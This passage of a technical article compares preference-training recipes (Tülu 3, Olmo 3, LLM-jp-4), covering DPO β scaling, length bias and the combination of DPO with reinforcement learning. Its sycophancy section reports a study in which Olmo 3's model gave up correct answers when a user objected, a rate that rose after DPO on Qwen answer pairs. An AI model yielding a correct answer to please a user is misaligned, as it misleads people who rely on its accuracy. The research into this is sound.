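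In the first set of tests, the model scored 55.7 before preference training, so some settings made it worse. Cutting one run from three epochs to one, with the same pairs, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. A comparison of two sources of negatives at a single setting could therefore mostly reflect which source suited that setting.

The values of β in these recipes aren't comparable either. Tülu 3 applies a β of 5 to per-token averages, so a pair's weight falls below 0.05 once the gap reaches 0.6 nats per token, or 180 nats in total for two 300-token answers. LLM-jp-4 applies a β of 0.5 to totals over the whole response, so the weight falls below 0.05 at a total gap of about 6 nats, whatever the length. For two 10,000-token reasoning answers, that is 0.0006 nats per token. Pairs of long answers should therefore contribute little after a tiny change per token, which would limit how far they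 can move the model.

### Length and sycophancy

Both kinds of pairs in Olmo 3 Instruct's data favoured long answers. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by 100 tokens or less. This made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but the model was stronger after reinforcement learning. LLM-jp-4's developers similarly dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

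Olmo 3's recipe also made its 7B Instruct model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected, a side effect that is harder to see in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then had a user insist that the answer was wrong. The Olmo model switched to an incorrect answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

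The pairs of Qwen answers were mainly responsible for the increase. Qwen3-32B gives in to this pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers probably mattered.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's sycophancy rate to the rejected model's explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates. The ratio formula predicts this kind of relationship. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so part of the correlation may reflect a gap in general ability.

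Inspecting the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. The official Tülu 3 model, trained on judged answers from many models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced its pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled. This is the clearest case in a released recipe where the source of the pairs determined the direction of drift, although the swap changed the chosen answers and the labelling as well as the rejected answers.

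### DPO and online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the negatives are fresh samples. Olmo 3 uses a form of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward are dropped because they contain no contrast. Training is asynchronous, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

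Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent efforts to build reasoning models skip preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. In their own tests, combining it with reinforcement learning worked best. The average score was 70.1 after SFT, and rose to 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning, based on one run of each.

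Earlier recipes kept DPO partly because it needed less computation than PPO. Llama 3's developers tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation and worked better. In Tülu 3's comparison, DPO took 4 hours on one machine and scored slightly higher than PPO, which took 28 hours on two. The team then used PPO after DPO, on tasks where a program could check the answer.

Several 2026 recipes still include a preference stage. LLM-jp-4 uses SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT and then APO, a variant of DPO. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using DPO for writing, instruction following and safety, and finds that it helps most on tasks where good answers are easier to recognize than to list.

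Later reinforcement learning can undo drift from DPO, but it doesn't always. The 7B Olmo 3 Think model's IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 during DPO, then rose to 88.2 during reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded following instructions. The Instruct model's sycophancy, however, stayed about the same during reinforcement learning.
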